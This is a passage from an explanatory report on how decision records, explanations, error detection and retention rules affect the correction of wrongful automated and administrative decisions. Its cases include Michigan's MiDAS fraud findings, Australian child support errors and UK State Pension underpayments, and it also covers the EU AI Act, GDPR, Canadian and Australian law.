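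The Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had decided to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people brought to the United States as children, saying that the programme was unlawful. In 2018 a new secretary defended the decision with additional policy reasons. The Court allowed her to elaborate on the original reason but not to add new ones, unless the department took a new decision. Brandes notes the Court's concern that people challenging an agency would otherwise have to respond to changing reasons.

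The rule applies to American agencies and not to private lenders, but the same problem can arise with a lender. Suppose Omar proves that the missed payments are not his, and the lender replies that it would have refused him anyway because he had recently changed jobs. The record of 3 March does not mention his employment, so this reason must be new, but nobody could tell that without the record. Brandes argues that records written after the decision have a similar problem, because a reader cannot distinguish an accurate one from a rationalisation.

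A successful challenge to the reasons does not guarantee a different result. After *Chenery*, the commission reached the same decision on grounds of its own, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The lender could likewise make a new decision based on Omar's employment, if its rules allow. He could then contest the new reason, and the lender would have to defend it.

### Explanation and justification

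A decision record would not help Omar much if it were only a row of codes and numbers. People contest reasons, and a sentence such as "We deducted ten points for two missed payments" gives him one he can dispute without learning how the program works.

That sentence explains the refusal but does not justify it. Brandes discusses the distinction between an explanation, which describes how someone made a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. To justify the deduction, the lender would need evidence that people with missed payments are less likely to repay, and the legal right to use this information. The record of Omar's application documents neither. The lender may have documented them when it designed the program, or may never have done so. If the deduction were far too large, the record would not show it, and the error would remain until somebody asked the lender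 to defend the rule.

The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg points out that explanations also serve the people who make rules and those who review decisions. A credit manager who reads the explanations of a hundred refusals may notice that old, trivial missed payments keep outweighing good incomes, and change the rule. A reviewer can use the explanation of a single refusal to decide which part of the record to examine first. Both uses are cooperative in Bordt and colleagues' sense, as long as nobody chose the explanations to protect the lender.

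### Explanations built from records

A lender can avoid some of these problems by generating its explanations from its records. Huynh and colleagues did this with their fictitious lender, using the provenance graph that links each decision to the data, software and people behind it. Software can follow the links back from a refusal and insert what it finds into prepared sentences. Omar's letter could look like this:

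| Sentence in the letter | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| "We refused your application on 3 March because it scored 28 points and we require 30." | The refusal, the score and version 7 of the program |
| "Your income of 38,000 gave you 38 points." | The application form and the score calculation |
| "We deducted 10 points for two missed payments." | The score calculation |
| "A credit agency reported these payments to us on 1 March." | The credit report |

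Omar can now see that the payments are not his and knows whom to contact. A reviewer can check each sentence of the letter against the record it cites, and writing the letter doesn't require a language model to guess why the program reached its decision.

Ren and colleagues likewise propose that, in reviews of trading agents, every statement in a readable account should cite the records it rests on. In their design, ordinary software keeps the records and replays decisions. A language model drafts the account from records it cannot alter, and a person signs off on the findings. The design has not yet been tested, but it would limit the damage from an invented reason, because a reader could look for the record that is supposed to support it.

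The lender still chooses which sentences to include and could leave out the one about missed payments. If a complex model had replaced the points rule, the graph would not show how the data led to the score. The letter would also repeat any falsehood in the record, such as a review that never took place, and cite the record as support.

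## Finding errors, tracing their cause and acting on them

A false entry in a decision record stays there until somebody compares it with something else. An institution can wait for complaints, check a random sample, compare its data with a second source, or learn of the error from outsiders who obtain its files. These methods find different errors:

| Method | What it finds well | What it misses | Does it identify everyone affected? |
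|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt people who notice them | Errors people never learn of, or that benefit them | No |
| Random sample | Common errors, including ones nobody complains about | Rare errors and errors confined to a small group | No, but it gives an estimate of their number |
| Second source | Missing entries and figures that differ | Errors that both sources share | Yes, if it covers every case, along with some false alarms |
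| Outsiders with access to files | Errors the institution has overlooked or hidden | Anything missing from the files they obtain | Rarely |

### Complaints and appeals

A single complaint can expose a widespread error. *Making things right* (Anderson, 2023) describes a 2018 complaint to Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman about a child support assessment. The Ombudsman's investigation led to the discovery of a fault in the computer systems of Services Australia, the agency responsible for these assessments. The systems had miscalculated incomes, and the agency eventually counted 47,488 affected cases.

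Almost none of the other people affected could have been expected to complain, because a person has to know about a decision, suspect that it is wrong and think a challenge is worth the trouble. Ana had a refusal letter and knew her own income. Her colleague who received 100 a month instead of 550 had an award letter and may never have checked the calculation. Services Australia offered to review any assessment that a customer questioned, but the Ombudsman, Anderson, objected that customers did not know about the error and so had no reason to ask.

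The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors. A low number may mean that the decisions are good, or that people did not appeal because the letters notifying them of the decisions went to old addresses.

### Random samples

A sample avoids this problem because the agency picks the cases. Suppose a share p of all decisions is wrong and the agency checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a correct decision, so the chance of finding at least one error is

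1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^299) of including at least one wrong decision. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 299 is enough for a scheme with 50,000 claims or five million. For the same chance of including an error that affects one decision in a thousand, the agency needs a sample of 2,995.

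The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. A reviewer who compares Ana's refusal only with her record will pass it, because 2,400 is above the limit. If reviewers miss half of the errors, the agency needs 598 cases instead of 299.

Random samples also often miss errors confined to a small group. If Ana's employer has 40 staff among 100,000 claimants, a sample of 299 has an 11 per cent chance of including any of them. Checking one claim from each employer against a payslip would find the doubled file, though it might take far more than 299 checks. Even a sample that finds an error leaves most of the victims unidentified. If 1,000 of 100,000 decisions were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain about three of them.

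Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made an error that few people would appeal against. According to 910 News' *Unemployment agency director testifies in House committee after audit* (2024), state auditors checked a random sample of fraud decisions from the pandemic and found that the agency had got the penalty wrong in 84 per cent of them. They estimated that it had undercharged people by possibly more than $800 million, and blamed software for much of this.

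Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the sample contained 25 cases, so the 84 per cent is 21 cases. That is enough to show a serious problem, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent.

### Second sources and outsiders

Comparing every case with a second source can produce a list of the people affected by errors, which a sample cannot. Accurso, in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, describes a study by Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart of 101 people in New Jersey who had each faced at least one criminal charge. The researchers compared reports on each participant from three sources. According to Maryland Today's *Study shows background checks don't always check out*, one man with two old drug convictions had another man's charges on his record, including attempted murder, because both had used similar aliases. He had trouble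 finding a decent job for decades. Rereading the false report would not have revealed the mix-up.

A mismatch shows only that two sources differ. Somebody still has to establish which one is wrong, or whether they measure the same thing. Two sources can also agree and both be wrong. If Ana's agency checked her income against a tax database that had loaded the same doubled payroll file, both records would show 2,400.

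Outsiders tend to get involved late, but they can compare records that the institution keeps separate. A journalist who requests a hundred appeal decisions may notice that different judges keep describing the same fault. Insiders can miss this pattern because the judges decide one case at a time and the staff who maintain the software may never read their decisions.

### Finding a fault by substitution

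Once somebody has noticed an error, the agency can look for its cause by replacing one recorded value at a time and recalculating. Suppose Lena receives a benefit that falls as her income rises:

benefit = 600 − t × (income − 150)

The record shows an income of 500 and a rate t of 0.6, so the agency paid her 600 − 0.6 × 350 = 390. Her payslip shows an income of 300, and the law sets the rate at 0.5.

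| Income | Rate | Benefit | Gain over the 390 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 | 390 | None |
| 300 | 0.6 | 510 | 120 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 425 | 35 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 525 | 135 |

The agency owes Lena 135, but the gains from correcting each error on its own add up to 155. The charge is an amount multiplied by a rate. The false income added 200 to the amount and the other error added 0.1 to the rate, so both gains include the same 200 × 0.1 = 20. Lena gains 120 and then 15 if the agency corrects the income first, or 35 and then 100 if it corrects the rate first, for a total of 135 either way. But two teams that each corrected one error from the original record would together pay her 20 too much.

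A more likely mistake is to stop looking after finding the first fault. If an agency discovers the wrong rate, pays Lena 35 and closes the case, it still owes her 100.

Two faults can also cancel out. If Lena had really earned 570, the correct benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × 420 = 390, which is what she received. A reviewer who checked only the final amount would find nothing wrong. Correcting only one fault would make the payment wrong, because correcting the income alone would cut it to 348 and correcting the rate alone would raise it to 425.

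Once the payslip and the law have shown which values are wrong, the agency also knows where to look for other people. The wrong rate leads to everyone whose benefit the agency calculated with that version of the rule, and the wrong income leads to everyone whose income came from the same faulty source. These groups overlap without being the same:

| Group | How to find it | Example | Paid | Correct | Owed |
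|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rate only | Same rule version, sound income source | Income of 400, correctly recorded | 450 | 475 | 25 |
| Wrong income only | Same income source, after the agency corrected the rate | Recorded income 500, true income 300 | 425 | 525 | 100 |
| Both | Same rule version and same income source | Lena | 390 | 525 | 135 |

If the records include the rule version but not the source of the income figure, the agency can find the first group and pay Lena her 35, but it can't find the people whose income figure is wrong for the same reason as hers.

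### Fraud findings in Michigan

The same Michigan agency had earlier made errors that cost people far more. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. Five of them later sued companies and officials involved in the system. One ruling in their case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), sets out how MiDAS worked:

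- It looked for differences between a person's claim and the wages or other information reported by employers.
- It sent the person a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days by post.
- If no answer arrived in time, it found that the person had committed fraud. It did the same if the person ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.
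- It sent notices that did not explain why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally, and demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.
- If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it had their tax refunds seized, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

MiDAS had no way to assess intent, although intent is what separates fraud from a mistake.

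Some of the discrepancies MiDAS found came from its own calculations. According to the claimants' complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other nine. Income spreading divides her $5,200 total evenly across the 13 weeks, at $400 each, so she appears to have lied nine times. MiDAS was comparing weekly reports with a quarterly average. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual incomes.

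The agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the five, listed wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency claimed it had overpaid her $362 a week, or $4,706 over 13 weeks, and added a penalty of $18,824. The identical figures strongly suggest averaging, but they do not show what Cole earned each week. During her bankruptcy, she signed a settlement admitting fraud.

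MiDAS did keep a useful record of who had acted. Each case had a log of its stages, and the word "batch" beside a stage meant that the software had changed it without human involvement. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, but her log showed "batch" beside the decisions, which were made seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The companies argued that staff had decided most of the five cases. The court considered this irrelevant because staff applied the same fixed rules as the software, and those rules required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. A name in the log was evidence that a person had acted, but not that they had used any judgement.

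### Warnings from appeals

Judges hearing appeals noticed a second cause early on. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, draws on appeal decisions and internal files the newspaper obtained under Michigan's freedom of information law. In April 2014, a judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had accurately reported quitting his job shortly before MiDAS started. The judge attributed the finding to a "glitch" in the new system. In January 2015, another judge found that MiDAS could not read faxed documents because the agency scanned them into separate software.

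The files suggest that the agency lost or corrupted some data when it moved from its old computer system to MiDAS. A consultant's report from May 2014 warned that source documents for transferred cases were often no longer available. In 2015, an official sent one appeal over denied benefits back to the agency because nobody could recreate the original decision for a hearing. The agency neither confirmed nor denied a problem with the transfer, so although the investigation found good evidence of one, it could not establish how many cases were affected.

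As with Lena's two errors, each cause affects a different group of people. Restoring Kester's report would have removed the basis for accusing him, but it would not have helped someone with complete data who never saw the questionnaire. Finding those people means looking for fraud findings based on an unanswered form.

Many people in that group could not have appealed in time. The agency posted notices to online accounts that people no longer used, or sent them to old addresses. Michelle Davison said she learned of the finding against her only when the federal tax authority told her that the agency had taken her refund. The notices also did not mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason.

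Even a prompt appeal did not guarantee protection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, while his protest was still pending. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money.

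In February 2016, the state's Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS. It found that judges had upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of fraud appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports that judges reversed or dismissed 64 per cent. They modified the remaining 28 per cent or sent them back to the agency. The audit figure covers only people who appealed, and the large majority did not, so it does not show that almost everyone accused was innocent, as some press reports took it to mean.

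### Stopping the system and undoing its decisions

The agency had already switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its director ordered this after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When the U.S. Department of Labor warned her in September that an automated system was not allowed to decide that someone had committed fraud, she disputed this, replying that the agency could find no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November.

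Switching off the automated fraud findings left the existing ones in force, and the agency kept collecting the debts. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop collection. The unit that handled bankruptcies had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid before sending a file to the state's lawyers. In January 2017, 17 months after the shutdown, the agency cited Patti Jo Cahoo's alleged fraud in asking a court not to release her from her debt. It issued a new decision in her case about a month later.

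At first, the agency doubted that it could reopen old cases. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016), a spokesman said that state law barred it from re-examining cases more than a year old, and that nothing was wrong with the system. Federal officials replied that the time limit did not apply because Michigan had broken federal law when it made the accusations. The state risked losing $100 million in federal funding.

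By December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93 per cent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). FOX 17 (2016) reported that 2,571 people were to receive refunds totalling $5.4 million. In January 2017, under pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, the agency agreed to review about 30,000 further cases in which staff had played some part (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The next month it settled a separate federal lawsuit, agreeing to suspend collection of the automated debts and review the decisions behind them.

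The completed review gives a better idea of the error rate than the appeals did, because it covered people who had not challenged their findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results for October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
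| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

That makes about 44,000 reversals. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period had ended through an appeal, so the review found about nine wrong findings that nobody had appealed for each case that ended this way. The lower figure for cases with an investigator may mean that people caught some errors, or that the two groups differed from the start. The error rate for those cases was still 44 per cent, which is very high for decisions that a person had supposedly checked.

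The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it had discovered that the quarterly wages an employer reported were not for the weeks when the person was out of work, which is the error that income spreading produces. Withdrawing the penalty was enough to correct the first group of cases, but for the second the agency also had to work out what the person had earned in each week.

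The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for the harm took longer. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed Bauserman and others to seek damages from the state, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The State of Michigan (2022) reports that a mediator had detailed records of how many people were affected, how much money the agency had taken and how much it had returned. The records were adequate on these points, but an earlier ruling had limited the claim to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, so the others were excluded whatever the records showed. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number covered at about 3,000. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the shutdown.

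### When a known error stays in place

Michigan's delay is not unusual. Public institutions often leave errors in official information, even when the errors are widely known. People build houses on flood plains that official maps mislabel, and employers reject applicants whose background checks list crimes they did not commit. Correction often depends on someone with a personal interest demanding it. An institution that discovers an error may also have no good way to tell the others that use the information.

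Services Australia said in 2019 that it would reassess every case affected by the Australian child support error, and it repaired the software in June 2020. In July 2021 it decided to correct only the 31,685 cases that were still active or had closed with money owing. It would leave uncorrected the 15,803 cases that had closed without arrears, a third of the total, and it did not plan to tell the people in those cases.

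The agency could identify these cases but knew little about them. Anderson found no evidence that it had examined them, individually or through a sample, and it had not estimated how much money was involved. It also had no proper record, made at the time, of why it had decided to leave them. Officials later offered reasons, but the person who made the decision had not considered them. Institutions make the same mistake when they fail to record the reasons for individual decisions.

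Services Australia's plan to do nothing responded to a real difficulty. One parent pays child support to the other, so correcting an old assessment in one parent's favour can leave the other with an unexpected debt, although neither caused the error. In November 2022, the Ombudsman suggested that the agency collect better data, take outside legal advice, look for remedies that would not harm either parent, and write to everyone affected. After doing the first two, the agency dropped its plan. It began writing to people in the closed cases to invite them to ask for an update, and would then decide case by case. This still relies on people to respond, but they now know that they can ask for an update.

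Institutions may also be reluctant to correct errors that bring them money. In Michigan, penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. This does not prove that the money caused the delay, but every refund meant giving up income the state had begun to use. The threat to federal funding gave the state a reason to correct the errors.

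An agency may also know the correct rule and decide not to apply it. SBS News reports that the Ombudsman found in a later investigation that Services Australia had knowingly broken child support law for six years, blocking payments to more than 16,000 parents who provided less than 35 per cent of their children's care. The agency argued that the law had unintended consequences because it required the main carer to pay a parent who did little of the caring. The Ombudsman answered that public servants cannot ignore legislation. Better records would not have changed the policy, since the agency had identified the problem in 2019. The agency needed to apply the law or persuade Parliament to change it.

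## How long records are kept and what the law requires

A decision record can help correct an error only if the record still exists when somebody discovers the error. Some laws require institutions to log what their systems do, or to explain a decision to the person affected. Data protection law also requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Some errors have stayed hidden for much longer than the minimum periods for keeping logs.

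### Logs under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, concern systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess benefit claims and that lenders use to score people's credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

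| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

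Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so a benefits system could probably comply without logging where it got a person's income figure. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

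The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for benefits and credit decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready. In 2025, an international standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight were still drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the late standards as central to the negotiations over the delay.

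The right to an explanation is in a different chapter that is not listed in the delay, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in the amended *Article 113* seems to apply. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it does not have to explain its decisions yet. Even if that argument fails, the deployer has no duty under the Act to keep the logs it would need for a good explanation.

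If a type of system is on the market before these rules start, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model indefinitely without the required logs. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The Act also leaves out much of the software that has caused large errors. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Ana's rent supplement program is one such system and, judging by the court records, so was the software that made Michigan's automatic fraud findings.

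### Explanation and deletion under the GDPR

The GDPR covers ordinary software as well as AI. For fully automated decisions with serious effects, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. When she asked the agency how it had reached this result, it withheld details, citing trade secrets.

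The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers. National law could not rule out access in all such cases.

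Because of the word "actually", an agency that has since changed its model needs a record of which version it used for CK. Otherwise it could explain the wrong version. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual can be accurate and still fail to reveal the error, as in Omar's loan refusal.

Ana may not have this right, because an official confirmed the refusal. She still has the right to a copy of her personal data, which would show her the false income of 2,400, and she can ask the agency to correct it. A copy of the data is more useful for finding this error than an account of the logic. Both rights are of little use once the agency has deleted the record.

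The GDPR's principle of storage limitation allows an institution to keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. The law sets no number of years, so the institution has to choose a retention period and justify it. The GDPR allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, and people cannot demand the erasure of data needed for legal claims. An institution could also argue that it needs records to correct errors discovered later, but it would have to justify keeping records of many correct decisions because a few might turn out to be wrong.

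Deleting records too early can also be unlawful. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), a man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his data over the previous two years. The city deleted this information after one year, although it kept his basic data for much longer. Under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that this did not fairly balance the man's interests against the city's burden, unless storing the information for longer would be an excessive burden. By the same reasoning, an agency that pursued Ana's debt for ten years would find it hard to defend deleting the record behind the debt after six months.

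### Canada and Australia

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments, but not to private lenders or the provinces. It covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules, so it would probably apply to a federal scheme like Ana's. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, document its decisions, and give the people affected a meaningful explanation. The government updated the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply.

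The directive does not set its own retention period. Canada's *Privacy Regulations* require federal institutions to keep personal information for at least two years after they last used it to make a decision about someone, unless that person agrees to earlier disposal. This gives people time to ask for the information. The GDPR does not set a general minimum retention period like this.

Australia has moved more slowly. In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme that relied on averaged incomes, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The commission wanted people to have a clear way to seek review and independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The government began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2026 drafting guidance still leaves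 the review of automated decisions to be considered for each new law, which suggests that Australia had no general framework when the office wrote it.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what kinds of personal information they use. Ana may learn from such a policy that software helps to decide claims, but she will not learn that her recorded income is wrong. A separate law, the Archives Act, generally prohibits federal agencies from destroying records without the National Archives' permission. How long they must keep a record depends on its type.

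### The UK State Pension underpayments

The largest test of retention rules so far may be a mostly human error in Britain's State Pension. Under the rules for people who reached pension age before April 2016, a pension could rise when a person's spouse retired or died, or when the person turned 80. For some of these increases, an official had to set a prompt in the computer system, and somebody had to act on it when the day came. Otherwise, the system kept paying the old amount.

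*Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes how pension errors continued for decades. Officials had to consult at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood. They sometimes failed to set prompts for follow-up work, and the Department for Work and Pensions gave new claims priority over acting on those prompts. From 2009, quality checks concentrated on recent changes, such as a new address, instead of the whole payment. The department also measured errors by sampling, but each year's underpayments were too small a share of its spending for the samples to reveal the problem.

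Pensioners and outsiders found the underpayments instead. From January 2020, the former pensions minister Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies sent the department examples. The department began investigating possible errors in April, and in August a full scan of its system confirmed a significant problem. The earliest underpayment found by 2021 dated from 1985. The amounts ranged from one penny to £128,448.37.

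The department estimated that it had underpaid 134,000 pensioners. It expected to pay £1,053 million to those it could trace, or about £8,900 each. That sum excluded more than 15,000 people whom the department did not expect to trace or pay, even through their next of kin.

In January 2021, the department began a systematic correction exercise. It scanned its systems for people in the affected groups, according to Sherlock (2025), a minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords. Officials then reviewed each case. The search did not depend on records of past decisions, which would have been little help because the usual fault was that nobody had made a decision. The National Audit Office found that staff made new mistakes in the first six months because the correction work relied on the same complicated rules and manual steps.

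The department declared the exercise complete in *State Pension underpayments* (2025), its last progress report, which covers cases up to 31 March 2025:

| Group | People, 2021 estimate | Underpayments found | Arrears, 2021 estimate | Arrears repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 53,000 | 47,004 | £339 million | £252.8 million |
| Widowed | 44,000 | 50,261 | £568 million | £483.4 million |
| Over 80 | 37,000 | 33,683 | £146 million | £68.5 million |
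| Total | 134,000 | 130,948 | £1,053 million | £804.7 million |

The final number of people was close to the first estimate, but the arrears were about a quarter lower. Before the final count, the department had raised its estimate to as many as 237,000 people and £1.46 billion, according to Which?'s *State pension underpayments hit £670m*. The final count includes some people who lost nothing overall because the department had overpaid them another benefit, and some dead pensioners for whom it could not find an estate to pay.

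Whether a person counted as underpaid also depended on the law. Before 2008, some pensioners whose spouse retired after them had to make a new claim to get an increase in their pension. The department did not review the cases of those who never claimed, because it had made no error in them, so better records would not have helped these pensioners. If they claim now, the department will backdate the increase by only 12 months.

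### Pensioners whose records were gone

The total also leaves out people who had died and whose records the department no longer had. For data protection reasons, it did not usually keep records for more than four years after a pensioner's death or, if the pensioner was married, the spouse's death. Suppose the department underpaid a widow from 1985 until she died in 2010. It would have deleted her record in about 2014, six years before it discovered the error. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the department did not know how many dead pensioners it had underpaid. The correction exercise could not count them all because its scans could find only people still in the system.

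Bell (2025), a minister, reported in the written parliamentary answer *State Retirement Pensions* that the department no longer had a record for about 2,500 dead customers whose relatives had contacted it. It might still review these awards if the relatives could supply old letters from the department and bank statements. The 2,500 are only a small part of the total, since most families had no reason to suspect an error.

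The department paused deletion when the correction exercise began, and the pause was still in place in April 2025. Accounts differ on which records survived. Bell answered that the department will have deleted the records of customers who died before 16 January 2021. But LCP, the pensions consultancy where Webb is a partner, reports in *Millions of pension records ‘set to be deleted’* that records of deaths since 2017 still exist. LCP's account fits better with a four-year rule that the department stopped applying in January 2021.

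LCP estimates that resuming the normal policy would delete about two million records of people who died from 2017 to 2020. Some of these records may be needed to correct another State Pension error, which involves missing credits for years spent raising children. The department estimates that this error affected 194,000 people, of whom 43,000 had already died. Their heirs could claim the money they were owed, about £127 million in total, but proving a claim is much harder without the department's records.

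### Retention periods and hidden errors

The State Pension error was unusually old, but six months would have been too short for other errors as well:

| Error | Time from its start until the institution stopped it or a court exposed it | Part covered by six months of records | Part covered by six years of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015 | The last 6 months | All |
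| Post Office Horizon | About 20 years, from 1999 to 2019 | The last 6 months | The last 6 years |
| UK State Pension | About 35 years, from 1985 to 2020 | The last 6 months | The last 6 years |

The last two columns assume that the retention period starts when the institution makes each decision. DWP started the period at a pensioner's death, so it could still correct decades-old awards to living pensioners. An institution that deletes its records six years after a customer leaves may be better able to correct an old error than one that deletes them ten years after each decision.

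Retention periods also reflect the needs of the institution. DWP's *Customer Records Retention Schedule* (2026), in effect since 2 February, sets a standard retention period for State Pension records, which ends 24 months after "live interest" in the case ends. Fraud investigations, debts, appeals and certain complaints count as live interest, so the department has to keep the record while they last, but a suspected error by the department is not listed. The schedule therefore protects people who have already appealed, but not those who do not yet know that the department underpaid them. It also does not mention the pause on deletion.

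Elsewhere in the schedule, how long a record is kept depends partly on whether the information could be replaced. When a divorcing couple shares a pension, the department keeps the calculations until the person claims the State Pension and for another 24 months, because the calculations "cannot be redone". It keeps the evidence in some complex relationship cases for five years, partly because collecting it again might be expensive or impossible. Other agencies could apply the same test. Ana's bank may be able to replace a missing payslip, but nobody can recover an import program's settings after an operator overwrites them.

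### Evidence held by a supplier

The organisation that must explain a decision may not have the records of it. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep only the logs that are under their control. If a benefits agency rents a system that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may hold all the logs, but Article 86 requires the agency, not the supplier, to give the claimant an explanation. If the supplier deletes its logs after six months and the claimant asks in the seventh, the agency and the supplier may both have complied with the logging rules, but the agency will have little to explain the decision with.

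The Act reduces this problem by requiring the supplier's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. An agency can therefore arrange to receive its own copy, but must do so before the logs expire. The amended Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights get documentation through the authority that supervises the market. That authority can request it from the supplier or the deployer, but can't get logs that neither of them kept.

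Records can also be lost when a contract ends. Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data on an agency's behalf must delete or return it when the service ends, as the agency chooses. An official who chooses deletion, perhaps because the new system cannot read the old files, may destroy the only evidence of how the old system made its decisions.

In credit scoring, the duty to explain can fall on the company that holds the evidence. The Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet as well as the phone company. She might still need records from both, because the agency might not know what the phone company did with her score.

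Canada's directive deals with suppliers more directly. It requires departments that use proprietary software to obtain and safeguard every released version, and to secure the right to access and test the system for audits, investigations and court cases. Departments therefore keep the old versions when a contract ends, at least for software they can store. A department that sends its data to a large language model on the supplier's servers is unlikely to receive a copy of the model.

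### The case for deletion

Deleting records protects people who received correct decisions, usually the great majority. An agency that makes a million decisions a year holds about 500,000 records if it keeps them for six months and six million if it keeps them for six years, and a thief who copies the whole database gets all of them. Older records are often less useful to the agency, but an old medical report or criminal conviction can still harm the person it describes.

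In May 2025, the Ministry of Justice announced that attackers had downloaded a large amount of data, going back to 2010, about people who had applied for legal aid in England and Wales. It warned that the data might include addresses, criminal histories and financial details. Benefit records contain similar information, and claimants usually cannot switch to an agency with better security.

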